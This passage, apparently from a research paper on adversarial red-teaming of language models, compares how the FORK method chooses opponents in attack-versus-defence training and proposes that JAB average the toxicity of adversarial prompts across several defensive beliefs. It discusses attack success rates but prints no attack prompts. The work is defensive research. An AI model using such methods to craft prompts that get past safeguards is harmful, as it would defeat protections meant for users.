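FORK uses the full set of results to choose opponents for the next round. It picks a mixture of saved versions that exposes the other side's current weaknesses and gives every old version some chance of being picked. When Man and colleagues trained only against the latest opponent, the final attack success rate on new tasks was 36.2%, compared with 31.1% for the full method. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 5.1-point difference is at best weak evidence that the choice of opponents matters.

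JAB could borrow the idea by testing each adversarial prompt with all four beliefs on the current list and averaging the defended toxicities. Each new prompt would need five outputs instead of two. Replacing one belief could change the defended half of a stored score by at most 0.25, whereas changing b* can now shift it by up to 1. The average would give some credit to prompts that get past only the weaker beliefs, so a developer who plans to use b* in a product should still record each prompt's toxicity with b* separately.
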